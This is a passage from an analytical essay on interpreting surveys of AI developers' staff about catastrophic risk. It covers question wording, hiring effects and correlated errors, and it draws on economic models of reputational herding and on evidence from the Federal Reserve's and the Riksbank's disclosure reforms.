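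Wording has a much larger effect on timelines. In the same survey, researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for when every occupation could be fully automated. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so most of this 69-year difference probably arises because the questions prompt people to imagine different things. The result also depends on whether the survey asks for the probability by a given year or the year when the probability reaches a given level, and AI Impacts uses both forms. A developer that asked only one question about timelines could publish a date decades away from the one its researchers would have given in answer to another.

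The same people can also give inconsistent answers to related questions. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on which of three questions about value METR used. Two of those questions should have produced equivalent answers but didn't. METR thinks value is closer to what matters for AI progress, since people may use AI to speed up tasks that were hardly worth doing. It suspects that respondents to Anthropic's earlier surveys were thinking mainly about speed.

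A question about catastrophe can cause more serious misunderstandings. Researchers might think it covers only the models their company has now, or every AI system anyone will ever build. They might assume that today's safeguards stay in place, that they improve, or that somebody steals the model and removes them. The same researcher could answer 1% assuming good safeguards and 20% assuming none. If the question doesn't specify these conditions, a wide spread may reflect different assumptions, but an outsider would take it as disagreement about the danger.

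In five follow-up conversations, Anthropic found that some participants had answered about a different threshold from the one the company meant, even though they worked there and knew what its entry-level researchers do. "Catastrophic risk from AI" is a vaguer phrase than "entry-level researcher", so a developer that asks its staff about catastrophic risk should expect more such misunderstandings.

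### Very small probabilities

Researchers asked about current models may want to give answers far below 1%. People are not used to numbers that small, and AI Impacts discusses the worry that someone who writes 5% may mean 0.01% or less. For a policymaker, a 5% chance of a disaster would justify stopping work, while a 0.01% chance might justify better precautions.

Careless answers distort the mean more than the median. Suppose 990 researchers put a risk at one in 100,000 and ten write 5% because it is the smallest number that comes naturally to them. The mean is then about 0.05%, roughly fifty times what nearly everyone believes, while the median stays at one in 100,000. But the median would also stay there if the ten meant 5% because they knew about a serious fault in the model. Outsiders would most want to hear from those researchers, but they can't tell from the numbers alone whether a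 high answer is careless or a warning.

Broad answer options hide the problem without solving it. For a question about replacing a junior researcher, METR's suggested "<1%" option would have been much better than "<50%". In a question about catastrophe, it would group someone who puts the chance at one in 150 with someone who puts it at one in a million.

### How hiring affects the result

Even if every researcher answered a perfectly clear question, the spread would depend on whom the company had hired. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On the claim that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Only ten or so safety researchers took part, most from a single fellowship program, so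 the exact gap is unreliable, but it is large enough to suggest that a developer's mix of staff could strongly affect its results.

Suppose 60% of a company's safety researchers and 20% of its other researchers think the risk is high. If safety researchers make up a tenth of the research staff, 24% of all researchers will report a high risk. If the company then expands its safety teams to three tenths of the staff, the figure rises to 32%, although nobody has changed their mind and the company may have become safer. Conversely, if the most worried researchers resign after a dispute, the next survey will look more reassuring.

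Reporting each team's results separately would reveal this effect but make answers somewhat less anonymous, and it would not show which group is right. Field found that the people least familiar with ideas from AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Like Anthropic's staff poll, this was a single survey, so it can't show whether knowledge shaped people's views or their views led them to the subject. Both probably happen at a developer, where safety researchers know more about how models fail but also chose the work because they expected failures to matter.

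Hiring also makes colleagues' errors more alike. Averaging independent guesses works because their errors partly cancel, but researchers at one company read the same internal documents and often share assumptions from before they joined. If the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, the average of *n* people is as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. With 1,000 researchers and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three independent people. Nobody knows *r* for judgments of AI risk, but even a much lower correlation would make the average of 1,000 employees far less accurate than the average of 1,000 independent people, and surveying more of the same staff would hardly help.

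A belief that circulates in one workplace can shift everyone's answers in the same direction, whether or not it makes them more accurate. METR saw a possible example among its own employees, who reported lower gains from AI than any other group in its survey. They knew that METR's earlier trial had found people overestimating such gains. METR leans towards thinking this knowledge made its staff more accurate, but accepts that they may have overcorrected.

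### Whether the forecasts are any good

Expert forecasts about AI have a mixed record, and most of the errors that can be checked were underestimates of progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events in many fields. Asked how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the superforecasters said 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. On the tournament's short-term questions, participants who were very worried about long-term catastrophe did about as well as those who were not. A good record on short-term questions may therefore help little in deciding whose estimate of catastrophe to trust.

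O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys that ask AI researchers for the probability of a catastrophe. They argue that such surveys treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hide how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They also advise skepticism about risk assessments from people with a political or financial stake, a group that would include most of a developer's staff. When they instead asked AI researchers for their single biggest worry, only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation each came up about three times as often.

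The 3% is consistent with AI Impacts' median of 5%. A researcher can believe that AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity and still worry more about misuse, which is already happening. The study also separated "alignment and control" and "malicious use" from existential risk, though either could end in a catastrophe. The 3% shows that a question about extinction makes people consider something they might not have raised themselves. A published spread of answers to such a question would not show how prominent the danger is in researchers' own thinking.

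The survey behind this critique dates from the summer of 2024, and 77% of its respondents worked at universities or research organizations. A developer's staff can see things that those respondents couldn't. In August 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, which appeared more powerful than its best public model. Employees could use it, but outside experts could not. Even a poorly calibrated insider may know more than a well-calibrated outsider about what the newest systems can do or how often they misbehave. This is the best argument for asking staff in particular, although it applies only to those who have worked with the model.

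Access to a model can also lead staff to overrate it. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff claimed several times that the model had independently produced a major research contribution. The company investigated and found that each contribution was real, but smaller than it had first seemed or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that it had investigated only the positive claims, so nobody knows whether staff had also overlooked contributions that were larger than they seemed.

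AI Impacts defends publishing researchers' guesses without claiming that they are reliable forecasts. Governments already act on guesses about AI when they decide whether to regulate it, and those guesses often come from fewer and less informed people. Surveys can also disprove claims about what researchers believe. Before AI Impacts began its work, people could say that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. The results showed this to be false, whether or not the worried researchers were right. Similarly, if a developer's staff survey found that a third of the researchers who worked on a model thought the risk report's "low" rating was wrong, the company could not truthfully imply that they all agreed with it, even if that third were poor forecasters.

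## Why going on the record changes what people say

A researcher can understand a survey question, have a clear view, and still give a different answer. Economists who study central banks often explain this kind of behaviour by career concerns, meaning that people act differently because they care how others will judge their competence. A committee member might hope for a better job later, or want other economists' respect. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, argue that career concerns are the main way the Federal Reserve's transcripts could affect its policymakers. The transcripts are published after five years, when they are too old to guide financial markets but can still make the people in them look clever or foolish.

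Wanting to look competent can make people prepare better, but it can also move them towards or away from the group's view. Which way they move depends on what the audience can see and how much they know about their own ability.

### Preparing better

The discipline effect is the main argument for putting people on record: they prepare better when others will see their contribution. For a committee member, this means spending more of the weeks between meetings studying the economy. The economist Bengt Holmström modelled the choice, and Hansen and colleagues give his condition for how much effort a person makes:

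*g*′(*a*ₜ) = the sum, over *s* = 1, 2, 3, …, of β^*s* × *h*ε / (*h*ₜ + *s* × *h*ε)

- *a*ₜ is the person's effort in period *t*, and *g*′(*a*ₜ) is the cost of a little more effort. That cost rises with effort, so a larger right-hand side means the person works harder.
- β is the discount factor, the value today of a benefit worth 1 in the next period.
- *s* counts periods into the future.
- *h*ₜ is the precision of what observers already know about the person's ability. It grows as they watch the person for longer.
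- *h*ε is the precision of what observers see in each period. Publishing a person's contributions raises it. (Precision is the inverse of variance, so higher precision means less noise.)

The right-hand side adds up the future benefits to the person's reputation from working harder now. Its first term is the discount factor multiplied by the weight that observers give to the next thing they see, relative to what they already know. With a discount factor of 0.9, that term has these values:

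| Precision of what observers already know | Incentive when they see little (*h*ε = 0.5) | Incentive when they see more (*h*ε = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer (1) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Veteran (10) | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Complete unknown (0.1) | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Disclosure raises the newcomer's incentive by 0.30 and the veteran's by about 0.11, because observers have already made up their minds about the veteran. Hansen and colleagues conclude that disclosure should motivate people most early in their careers. The complete unknown in the bottom row is an exception. Observers know so little about this person that even noisy evidence shifts their opinion a lot, so disclosure adds less.

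How much the discipline effect matters also depends on who does the preparation. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, consider it secondary on the FOMC, whose members have large staffs to brief them and already know that their decisions are important. A researcher at an AI developer has no staff to work out their personal estimate of catastrophic risk and may never have needed to form one, so extra preparation could improve their answer more.

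### Moving towards the group

When people know that others will see their contribution, they move towards the group's view. This conformity effect may lead them to leave out the information that made their opinion worth having.

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed how this could happen among company managers. Two managers decide, one after the other, whether to invest. Each has private evidence, which is informative if the manager is able and noise if not, and neither knows whether they are able. Suppose the first invests and the second's evidence is unfavourable. Scharfstein and Stein assumed that able managers tend to make the same mistakes, so a disagreement suggests that at least one of the two is not able. The second manager can avoid that impression by investing too. If the investment then fails, the second manager's reputation suffers less than it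 would from being wrong alone.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that herding doesn't usually require shared mistakes. Suppose 60% of investments succeed and each manager's evidence is right 70% of the time. Once the first manager invests, the estimated chance of success rises to 78%. If the second manager's evidence is unfavourable, the estimate falls back to 60%. Investing is still more likely to look right than staying out, so the second manager invests whatever the evidence, and observers learn nothing from the decision.

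Researchers who all answer a survey at the same time can't copy one another in this way. But if they have read the company's risk report, its conclusions could influence them much as the first manager's decision influences the second.

In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) distinguishes between seeing what an expert did and seeing how it turned out. Seeing the outcome helps the audience, but seeing the action can hurt it because the expert may start doing whatever an able person would be expected to do.

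In Prat's example, an expert has to say which of two equally likely conditions holds. Half of all experts are able. An able expert always recognizes the first condition but can only guess when the second holds, and the other experts guess every time. An expert whose evidence points to the first condition is therefore more likely to be able. If the audience sees both the answer and whether it was right, every expert has a reason to name the first condition whatever the evidence, and experts are right half the time. If the audience sees only whether the answer was right, experts follow their evidence and are right five times in eight. The audience also learns something about who is able, which it can't do when everyone gives the same answer.

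Readers of published estimates of catastrophic risk would probably have no outcome to check them against, so they would have to judge researchers by whether their estimates sounded like those a capable researcher would give. This can push researchers towards alarming answers as well as reassuring ones. If people think that only the best researchers notice subtle dangers, a researcher who has noticed none has a reason to report one anyway.

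Conformity can arise even when people speak simultaneously and nobody learns who was right. In *On Committees of Experts*, Visser and Swank (2005) model a committee whose members are unsure of their own competence. Able members see the situation correctly and therefore agree, so any disagreement is evidence that somebody is not able. Members argue in private and then present a united front. Those who lost the argument have as much reason to do this as those who won.

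Being the only dissenter can badly damage a person's reputation. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) gives formulas for how observers judge the ability of three committee members whose discussion is public. If observers start by giving each member a 50% chance of being able, unanimity raises that to 64%. If one member disagrees with the other two, the dissenter falls to 17% and the others stay at 50%. The drop is so large because able members in this model are never wrong. Most people who follow AI know that capable researchers disagree about catastrophic risk, so a real dissenter should lose less.

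Swank and colleagues predict that members facing such a penalty will hold the real debate before the official meeting. They can compare views over lunch or in a colleague's office, agree on a position, and then repeat it for the record. In a related prediction quoted by Hansen and colleagues, Alan Greenspan told Congress in 1993 that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

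If everyone attends the earlier meeting, the official record shows agreement and the public learns no more than before. If only some attend, the decision can get worse. Two Federal Reserve governors who work in the same building might settle their differences before a regional bank president arrives. The president might have information that would have decided the matter, but by then the other two have agreed on what to say. Similarly, a team at an AI developer could discuss a survey in a chat channel before anyone filled it in. The survey wouldn't set interest rates as the Fed's meeting does, so the main damage would be to the published spread, where answers shaped by one conversation would appear as a dozen independent judgments.

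### Moving away from the group

Some people would rather stand out. In models of exaggeration, they move away from the group's view in order to look well informed.

Suppose the consensus estimate of a risk is 2%, and two researchers see the same new evidence pointing to 20%. The first is good at reading such evidence, gives it 80% of the weight, and arrives at 16.4%. The second is less reliable, so should give it only 30% of the weight and arrive at 7.4%. If readers know that able people rely more on their own evidence, an estimate far from the consensus looks like a sign of ability, and the second researcher is tempted to report 16.4% too.

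Levy found in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (2004) that decision makers who care about their reputation contradict public information too often, including other people's recommendations. Some refuse to consult advisers even when the advice is free, presumably because needing advice looks weak. For researchers, this could mean not reading a colleague's analysis before giving an estimate, or reading it and then deliberately disagreeing.

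In Prendergast and Stole's model (*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, 1996), a manager who wants to seem a fast learner exaggerates new information at first but later becomes too unwilling to change course. That later reluctance is one source of the consistency effect. Young managers conform in other models, so inexperience strengthens the motive to impress but doesn't determine whether people exaggerate or conform.

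Whether people understate or exaggerate how far they differ from the consensus depends largely on whether they know how good their own information is. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, analysed an expert whose audience eventually learns the truth. Experts who don't know their own ability shade their reports towards what everyone already expected, because an extreme report suggests bad information. For experts who do know their ability, the result depends on what the audience thinks it is getting. If it expects their raw evidence, they remain somewhat cautious, though less so the abler they are. If it expects their overall estimate, they want to exaggerate. A probability given in a survey is an overall estimate, so a researcher who is confident of their ability has a reason to exaggerate.

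Ottaviani and Sørensen also found that experts who care about their reputation can almost never reveal everything they know. If the audience took every report as honest, some experts could improve their reputations by reporting something else, so the audience would be wrong to believe them. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999), an earlier version of this work, concluded that an expert can still credibly convey the direction of the evidence but not its strength. Readers could trust a researcher's claim that the risk is higher than most people think, but not the exact figure. That would be a serious loss for anyone reading a spread of risk estimates, who mostly wants to know whether researchers put the risk at 3% or 30%.

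### What an answer of 11% could mean

Suppose the consensus is 2% and each person reports the average of their private estimate and the consensus. Someone who believes the risk is 20% reports 11%, while someone who agrees with the consensus still reports 2%. Their answers are 9 percentage points apart, although their private estimates differ by 18. The gap between any two people is halved in the same way, so the published spread is half as wide as the real one.

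Suppose instead that people exaggerate, reporting a figure 1.5 times as far from the consensus as their true estimate. If the consensus is 2%, someone who believes 20% reports 29%, and the published spread is 1.5 times as wide as the real one.

An answer of 11% could come from a conformist who believes 20%, an honest person who believes 11%, or an exaggerator who believes 8%, and a reader can't tell which. The shape of the spread doesn't help, since a narrow spread could reflect either real agreement or strong conformity. Readers need to know something about the respondents' incentives before they can infer much about their disagreement from the width of the spread.

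Conformity could also delay the news that researchers' estimates have changed. Suppose everybody's true estimate rises from 2% to 10% after a new model behaves badly, but each person still reports the average of their true estimate and the last published median. The next survey would show 6%, the one after that 8%, and the one after that 9%. If the developer ran the survey once a year, outsiders would take three years to see most of a change that had happened at once, and they would see the gradual rise as growing concern.

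### Which way a developer's staff would lean

Central bankers are an imperfect guide to AI researchers, but the models help identify which features of a researcher's position to look at, the most important being uncertainty about one's own expertise. A researcher can find out within days whether a training method works, but gets almost no feedback on estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Few researchers can therefore know whether they are good at estimating that risk, and people who don't know tend to conform. Some will be confident anyway, perhaps because they have been right about other things, and they are the most likely to exaggerate.

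The conformists' answers depend on whose good opinion they want, and managers' opinions matter because they affect promotions. Visser and Swank quote Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, as saying that "a young, career-oriented president who's got a family to feed" tended to oppose the governors more mildly. A young researcher whose manager helped write the risk report is in a similar position, and may treat the report's rating as the consensus.

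Safety researchers may care more about their standing with other safety researchers, many of whom work elsewhere and would think a very low estimate naive. Suppose everyone at a company privately believes the risk is 10%. Safety researchers average that with the 20% they think their peers expect, and report 15%. Other staff average it with the 2% they think their own peers expect, and report 6%. The published spread then shows two groups nine points apart, although nobody disagrees. Conformity makes a spread too narrow when everyone conforms to the same view, but it can create the appearance of disagreement when people conform to different groups.

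Apart from wanting to look competent, staff who own shares in the company have a financial reason to play down risk, because an alarming result could lower the value of those shares. The effect on a single answer should be small. Suppose an alarming survey would reduce the value of an employee's $2 million in shares by 10%, or $200,000. If there are 1,000 respondents and each affects the result equally, that employee's answer accounts for only about $200 of the loss, and few people would lie about the risk of a catastrophe for $200. Owning shares more likely makes people want to believe that the company is safe, which would lower their honest estimates. The incentive to lie would be stronger if one answer could make headlines by itself, as a lone estimate of 90% might.

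Loyalty to an employer could raise or lower the risk estimate an employee gives. An employee who thinks the company is more careful than its rivals might give a low estimate to protect it from regulation that would let those rivals catch up. An equally loyal employee of a company that campaigns for regulation might give a high one.

Reputation may also correct some of these biases. Members of the FOMC want to look unbiased as well as competent, so those who usually favour high or low rates have a reason to hide it. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that this effect outweighs the other distortions from career concerns, and that reputation makes the committee's recommendations more accurate overall. Researchers known for gloomy predictions, or for dismissing every concern, might likewise think harder before doing so again. This argument is weaker for catastrophic risk, where a biased estimate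 is harder to spot.

### What anonymity removes

If a developer publishes the answers without names, outsiders can't credit or blame any one person for them. Respondents then lose most of their reason to conform to please future employers or to exaggerate to impress other researchers. Anonymity should therefore bring the published spread closer to what people believe, whichever motive was stronger.

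Anonymity eases worries about promotion only if the company can't identify respondents either. Anthropic could go back to five of the sixteen employees in its Claude Opus 4.6 survey because their answers were anonymous to the public but not to their employer. Respondents may care most about what people inside the company think of them. Visser and Swank recall that the historian Arthur Schlesinger kept his doubts about the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion to himself in White House meetings because he feared it would seem presumptuous for a college professor to contradict the heads of government departments. The meetings were secret, so he was worried about how he would look to the other people in the room.

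Even perfect anonymity doesn't remove the pressures that come from equity and loyalty, since those pressures depend on the overall result. Anonymity may also make deliberate distortion easier, because a researcher who wants to move the average can enter 0% or 95% without having to defend it.

People also share their group's reputation. Levy (2007), in *Decision making in committees*, studied committees that publish their decision but not individual votes. The public then judges every member by the group's decision, and members go along with existing biases. For example, if a reform needs a supermajority, they vote against it more often. Publishing individual votes removes this effect, although Levy found that secrecy can still produce better decisions under the right voting rule. If a developer reports a safety team's results separately, the team's members might similarly shade their anonymous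 answers to protect its reputation.

Anonymity also doesn't stop people from sincerely adopting their colleagues' views. In the example of the two managers, the first manager's decision was evidence, and a sensible person would take it into account even with no reputation to protect. An anonymous survey would therefore still contain the errors that colleagues share.

Anonymity also removes the reward for preparation. If observers can't connect an answer to a person, *h*ε in Holmström's condition is zero, and so is every term on the right-hand side. The newcomer whose incentive rose from 0.30 to 0.60 under disclosure now has no career reason to prepare. This might matter little for safety researchers, because many of them already think about catastrophic risk as part of their job. An engineer who works on data centres would have to set aside an afternoon to produce a careful estimate, and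 would get no more credit for it than for a quick guess.

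## What happened when the Federal Reserve and the Riksbank revealed who said what

Theory does not settle whether people who go on the record mostly prepare better or mostly conform. Economists have studied this at two central banks that began, on a known date, to reveal who had said what. The Federal Reserve agreed in 1993 to do so with a delay of five years, and the Riksbank began in 2007 to do so with a delay of about ten days.

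### The transcripts that members didn't know about

From the mid-1970s, Federal Reserve staff taped FOMC meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed that staff then erased the tapes. Staff did record over them, but they first typed up a nearly verbatim transcript and kept a copy. Hansen and colleagues recount that most members found this out on a conference call on 15 October 1993. At the time, Henry Gonzalez, a congressman angry about the Fed's secrecy, was pressing it to publish more. The Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts with a five-year lag, and in February 1995 it formally adopted the same rule for future meetings.

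Alan Greenspan, then the chairman, had argued against this. In the testimony where he predicted "bland pronouncements", he said that members tried out new ideas at FOMC meetings, rejected many of them, and changed their minds as they heard more evidence. He said this process would stop working if members had to worry about "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" becoming public.

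The Fed already published each member's vote, so the transcripts added what members had said before voting. This revealed much more disagreement, because members often objected to a proposal and then voted for it. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, read the transcripts and recorded whether each member agreed with the interest rate Greenspan proposed. Members disagreed with him about 30% of the time in discussion, but the official dissent rate was 7.5%. Meade notes a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where justices dissented in 40% of private conference votes and 9% of published decisions.

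Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used such records to test Greenspan's warning. They compared how often members voiced disagreement with him before and after the change, across 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997. Members voiced disagreement less often once they knew the public would eventually read their words. In an earlier version of the paper, Meade and Stasavage (2004) reported that the change also affected dissent over the "bias", the committee's signal about where rates might go next.

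This looks like the conformity effect, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other explanations. The economy changed in those years, so members might have had less to disagree about. Even if publication was the cause, members may have moved their arguments elsewhere instead of dropping them. Swank and colleagues used the same data to support their theory that the real debate moves to private conversations before the meeting.

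### Newcomers and veterans

Hansen and colleagues tried to separate the effects of publication from other changes at the time. They studied the 19 people on the committee when the news broke, using meetings from four years before to four years after, and analyzed the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first part, members present their reading of the economy, which they have usually prepared in advance. In the second, the chairman proposes a policy. This gives the others a clear position to agree or disagree with, and they have to improvise more when they respond.

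The policy discussion became less conversational. The average member spoke about 30% more words but made 15.7% fewer separate statements, a drop of about one per meeting. Members also asked 29.4% fewer questions, going from about 1.4 each per meeting to one, and used 44.6% more numbers. These changes fit Greenspan's prediction that members would read out prepared positions instead of testing ideas on one another.

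But these averages have the same weakness as Meade and Stasavage's comparison. Hansen and colleagues therefore also asked whether newcomers changed more than veterans, as they should if members were worried about their reputations. They estimated this equation:

*y*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + η × *Experience*ᵢₜ + φ × *After*ₜ × *Experience*ᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

- *y*ᵢₜ measures what member *i* did at meeting *t*, such as the number of questions asked.
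- αᵢ is the member's own usual level, which allows for the fact that some people talk more than others.
- δₜ captures anything that affected everyone at that meeting, such as a recession.
- *Experience*ᵢₜ is the number of years the member had worked in the Federal Reserve System.
- η is the effect of an extra year's experience before the change.
- *After*ₜ is 1 from November 1993 and 0 before.
- φ is how much the effect of an extra year's experience differed after the change.
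- εᵢₜ is the variation left over.

For the use of numbers in the economic discussion, φ was −0.21. Newcomers therefore increased their use of numbers by 4.2 per meeting (0.21 × 20) more than colleagues with 20 more years of experience did, or about half the average before the change. The table gives the other results, also as a percentage of the average before the change.

| Measure | Average change, economic discussion | Average change, policy discussion | Newcomers relative to veterans, economic discussion | Newcomers relative to veterans, policy discussion |
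|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +9.5% | +29.9% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Statements | no clear change | −15.7% | no clear change | −33.7% |
| Questions | no clear change | −29.4% | no clear change | −52.1% |
| Numbers | +53.2% | +44.6% | +48.1% | +77.8% |

Hansen and colleagues also used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together, to estimate how much each person talked about subjects such as inflation or trade. Relative to veterans, newcomers brought a wider range of subjects to the economic discussion after the change, but in the policy discussion they kept to a narrower range and sounded more like their colleagues. The researchers interpret the wider range in the economic discussion as better preparation and the shift in the policy discussion as conformity.

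### How strong the evidence of conformity is

Hansen and colleagues also used the topic model to measure dissent indirectly. They identified the subjects members tended to talk about when they disagreed with Greenspan, and used these to estimate each member's probability of agreeing with him. The probability rose by about three percentage points for newcomers relative to veterans. That is a small effect if members were supposedly too worried about their reputations to speak freely.

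The result also depends on the measure of dissent. Meade and Stasavage's measure, based on reading the transcripts, shows that average dissent across all members fell after the change. When Hansen and colleagues used it to compare newcomers with veterans, they found no statistically significant difference, although the estimate pointed towards more conformity among newcomers. Their own measure showed a difference between newcomers and veterans but no significant change in the average. If publication had strongly discouraged dissent, both measures should have shown it in both comparisons.

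The evidence that members argued less with one another is firmer, but editing could account for some of it. The Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, and removing short interjections would reduce the number of statements even if members behaved the same. Comparing newcomers with veterans at the same meeting mostly corrects for this, unless the editors cut more from one group than the other.

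The committee's membership was also changing. President Clinton appointed governors with more academic backgrounds, who might have made the discussion more technical whatever the rules were. Limiting the study to the 19 people already on the committee reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since those 19 might have adapted to their new colleagues. Hansen and colleagues found similar results when they included all members and controlled for how many had doctorates.

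Hansen and colleagues note that the political scientists Woolley and Gardner also found less interaction, with fewer speakers per hundred words of transcript. But when Woolley and Gardner counted the words people use to give reasons and draw conclusions, they found that publication had no independent effect on how much members reasoned. The amount of reasoning depended a good deal on who chaired the committee, and members reasoned more when they disagreed more often. A member can give as many reasons in a prepared speech as in an argument, though those reasons may go unchallenged.

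### Whether better preparation made up for it

Members reveal less of what they know when they conform, but preparing gives them more to reveal. To find out which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues measured each member's influence. Their method resembles the one search engines use to rank web pages, in which a link from an important page counts for more. A member scored highly if other influential members later talked about the same subjects, in that meeting or the next.

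Newcomers became more influential relative to veterans after the change. Their influence on what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting rose by between 1.6% and 12.4%, depending on how similarity was measured. Hansen and colleagues conclude that discipline outweighed conformity, because colleagues would have had less reason to follow newcomers if the newcomers had become less informative.

That inference is reasonable, but influence over the choice of subjects is an imperfect measure of information. A newcomer trying hard to fit in might guess what Greenspan was about to raise, raise it first, and so look influential. The paper also says that its result doesn't show that monetary policy improved.

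Another check weakens the evidence for discipline. Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, using only meetings before the real one. They should have found no effect, and mostly they found none. But newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion appeared to rise by 47.5% relative to veterans, almost the same as the 48.1% for the real change. The 1990 estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant, and they treat it as noise, but it still makes the 48.1% less convincing. The increase in the policy discussion is better evidence, because the fictional 1990 change produced a 27% fall there.

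Iaryczower and colleagues estimated how often members recommended the right policy. They used deliberations from 1970 to 2008 and a statistical model to infer whether the economy needed looser or tighter policy. They found that publication reduced dissent on average but improved recommendations overall, making them better in recessions but worse in booms. Their result supports Hansen and colleagues' conclusion, although it depends on strong assumptions, including that some members are experts who always know the true state of the economy.

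The two studies agree less on who conformed. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that the change made governors conform more and the presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks conform less. Hansen and colleagues found that their main results became stronger when they left the governors out. Both could be right, since new presidents may have become more cautious than experienced ones while presidents as a group became less cautious. But the FOMC evidence gives no clear indication of which of a developer's researchers would conform.

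### Dissents under an unchanged rule

The Fed has kept the five-year rule since then, while the number of dissents has risen and fallen. MUFG's *New Era of Fed FOMC Dissent Expected* (2026), a research note from a commercial bank, describes frequent dissents from the mid-1960s to the early Greenspan years, including more than ten in 1980 as inflation peaked. Dissents were much rarer in the later Greenspan years and under most of the chairs who followed.

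The change was sharpest among the governors, who rarely dissented after the mid-1990s. Apel and colleagues report that none did between 2005 and September 2024. The transcripts may not be the cause, even though the decline in dissent began soon after the Fed agreed to publish them. Governors began dissenting again in 2024, and did so more often in 2025 than at any time since the late 1990s, although the Fed still published transcripts after five years. According to the Fed's statements, governors dissented in both directions in 2026, with Stephen Miran wanting a lower rate in April and Lisa Cook a higher one in October.

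Customs and personalities probably explain more of this history than disclosure does. Lacker (2024), in *Changing Governance Practices Seem to Have Reduced the Diversity of Views*, argued that the way the Fed was run had narrowed the range of opinion on the committee. In January 2026, MUFG expected dissents to stay more common than in the previous 30 years, but thought the number would depend on who succeeded Jerome Powell as chair and how political monetary policy became. If customs and personalities do matter more, a developer's managers could affect how freely staff disagree at least as much as its publication rules do.

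### Names in the Riksbank's minutes

The Riksbank's reform should have affected its board members more, because outsiders could read what each member had argued within days. According to the official proposal in May 2007, names would help people forecast the bank's decisions and evaluate its policy. Apel and colleagues compared 59 sets of anonymous minutes from February 2000 to May 2007 with 66 sets from June 2007 to April 2018 that included names.

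Members began to explain themselves more fully. After allowing for the financial crisis, the board's experience and several other factors, the authors estimate that the minutes became about 2,400 words longer. The average length over the whole period was about 6,600 words. Members also referred more often to research and data.

As at the Fed, there was less interaction after the reform. The raw average fell from about 18 contributions per meeting to 14. With statistical adjustments, Apel and colleagues estimate a much larger fall of 13.5 contributions per meeting, so the size of the decline is hard to judge.

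Members may have given longer explanations without thinking harder. Apel and colleagues prefer the term "effort effect", because they find it hard to believe that six full-time policymakers had been neglecting to think about interest rates. They are more confident that members worked harder at explaining their views than at forming them. Lars Heikensten, who was governor before the reform, told them he didn't think naming members affected how much effort they put into forming a view.

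The less lively meetings may not have mattered much either. Board members meet several times with staff while preparing a decision, and in an earlier survey they said they seldom came to the final meeting unsure how to vote and very rarely changed their minds there. If most of the persuasion had already happened, publication could make the final meeting more formal without making the decision worse. The public would then have been reading members' finished arguments and seeing little of how they had reached them.

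The Riksbank evidence has some weaknesses that the Fed evidence doesn't:

- Staff write the minutes, and naming the speakers changed how they wrote them. Before the reform, the minutes read more like a summary of the discussion. Apel and colleagues decided not to count questions partly for this reason, but the change in style could also have affected their counts of words and contributions.
- The authors couldn't reliably tell who had said what in the anonymous minutes, so they couldn't compare newcomers with veterans.
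- The board chose the reform itself. Members who would have reacted badly to being named might have resisted it, so a board that had publication forced on it could behave differently.

In February 2007, the Riksbank had also begun to publish a forecast of its own interest rate, which gave members something new to discuss and could by itself have lengthened the minutes. To check, Apel and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned the forecast path or the interest rate, along with the sentences on either side, and in a stricter version three sentences on each side. The main results for length, data, research and interaction remained. The forecast is therefore unlikely to explain all of them, although it may also have changed how members discussed other subjects.

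### Becoming slower to change one's mind

Apel and colleagues also looked for a consistency effect, in which people become slower to change a view once it is on record under their name. After the reform, members referred to what they had said at earlier meetings an estimated 0.44 more times per meeting, compared with an average of 0.79 over the whole period. The vocabulary of consecutive meetings also became more similar.

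The interest-rate forecast is harder to rule out as an explanation for self-references. In one of the authors' examples, a member recalls how she had wanted people to interpret the forecast published in February. A member who had endorsed a published forecast had a new reason to mention it later, whether or not the minutes gave names. The authors' table of results without the interest-rate sentences does not report self-references.

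Martin Flodén, who spent eleven years on the Riksbank's board, said in a 2024 speech quoted by Apel and colleagues that named minutes made it harder for members to change position quickly and without a good justification. He thought this could be both good and bad, but suspected that the benefits dominated because policy became more predictable. In a 2011 review for the Swedish parliament, Goodhart and Rochet thought that the Riksbank's meetings had become "something of a spectator sport" and risked exaggerating the splits within the board, though they didn't specifically blame the named minutes.

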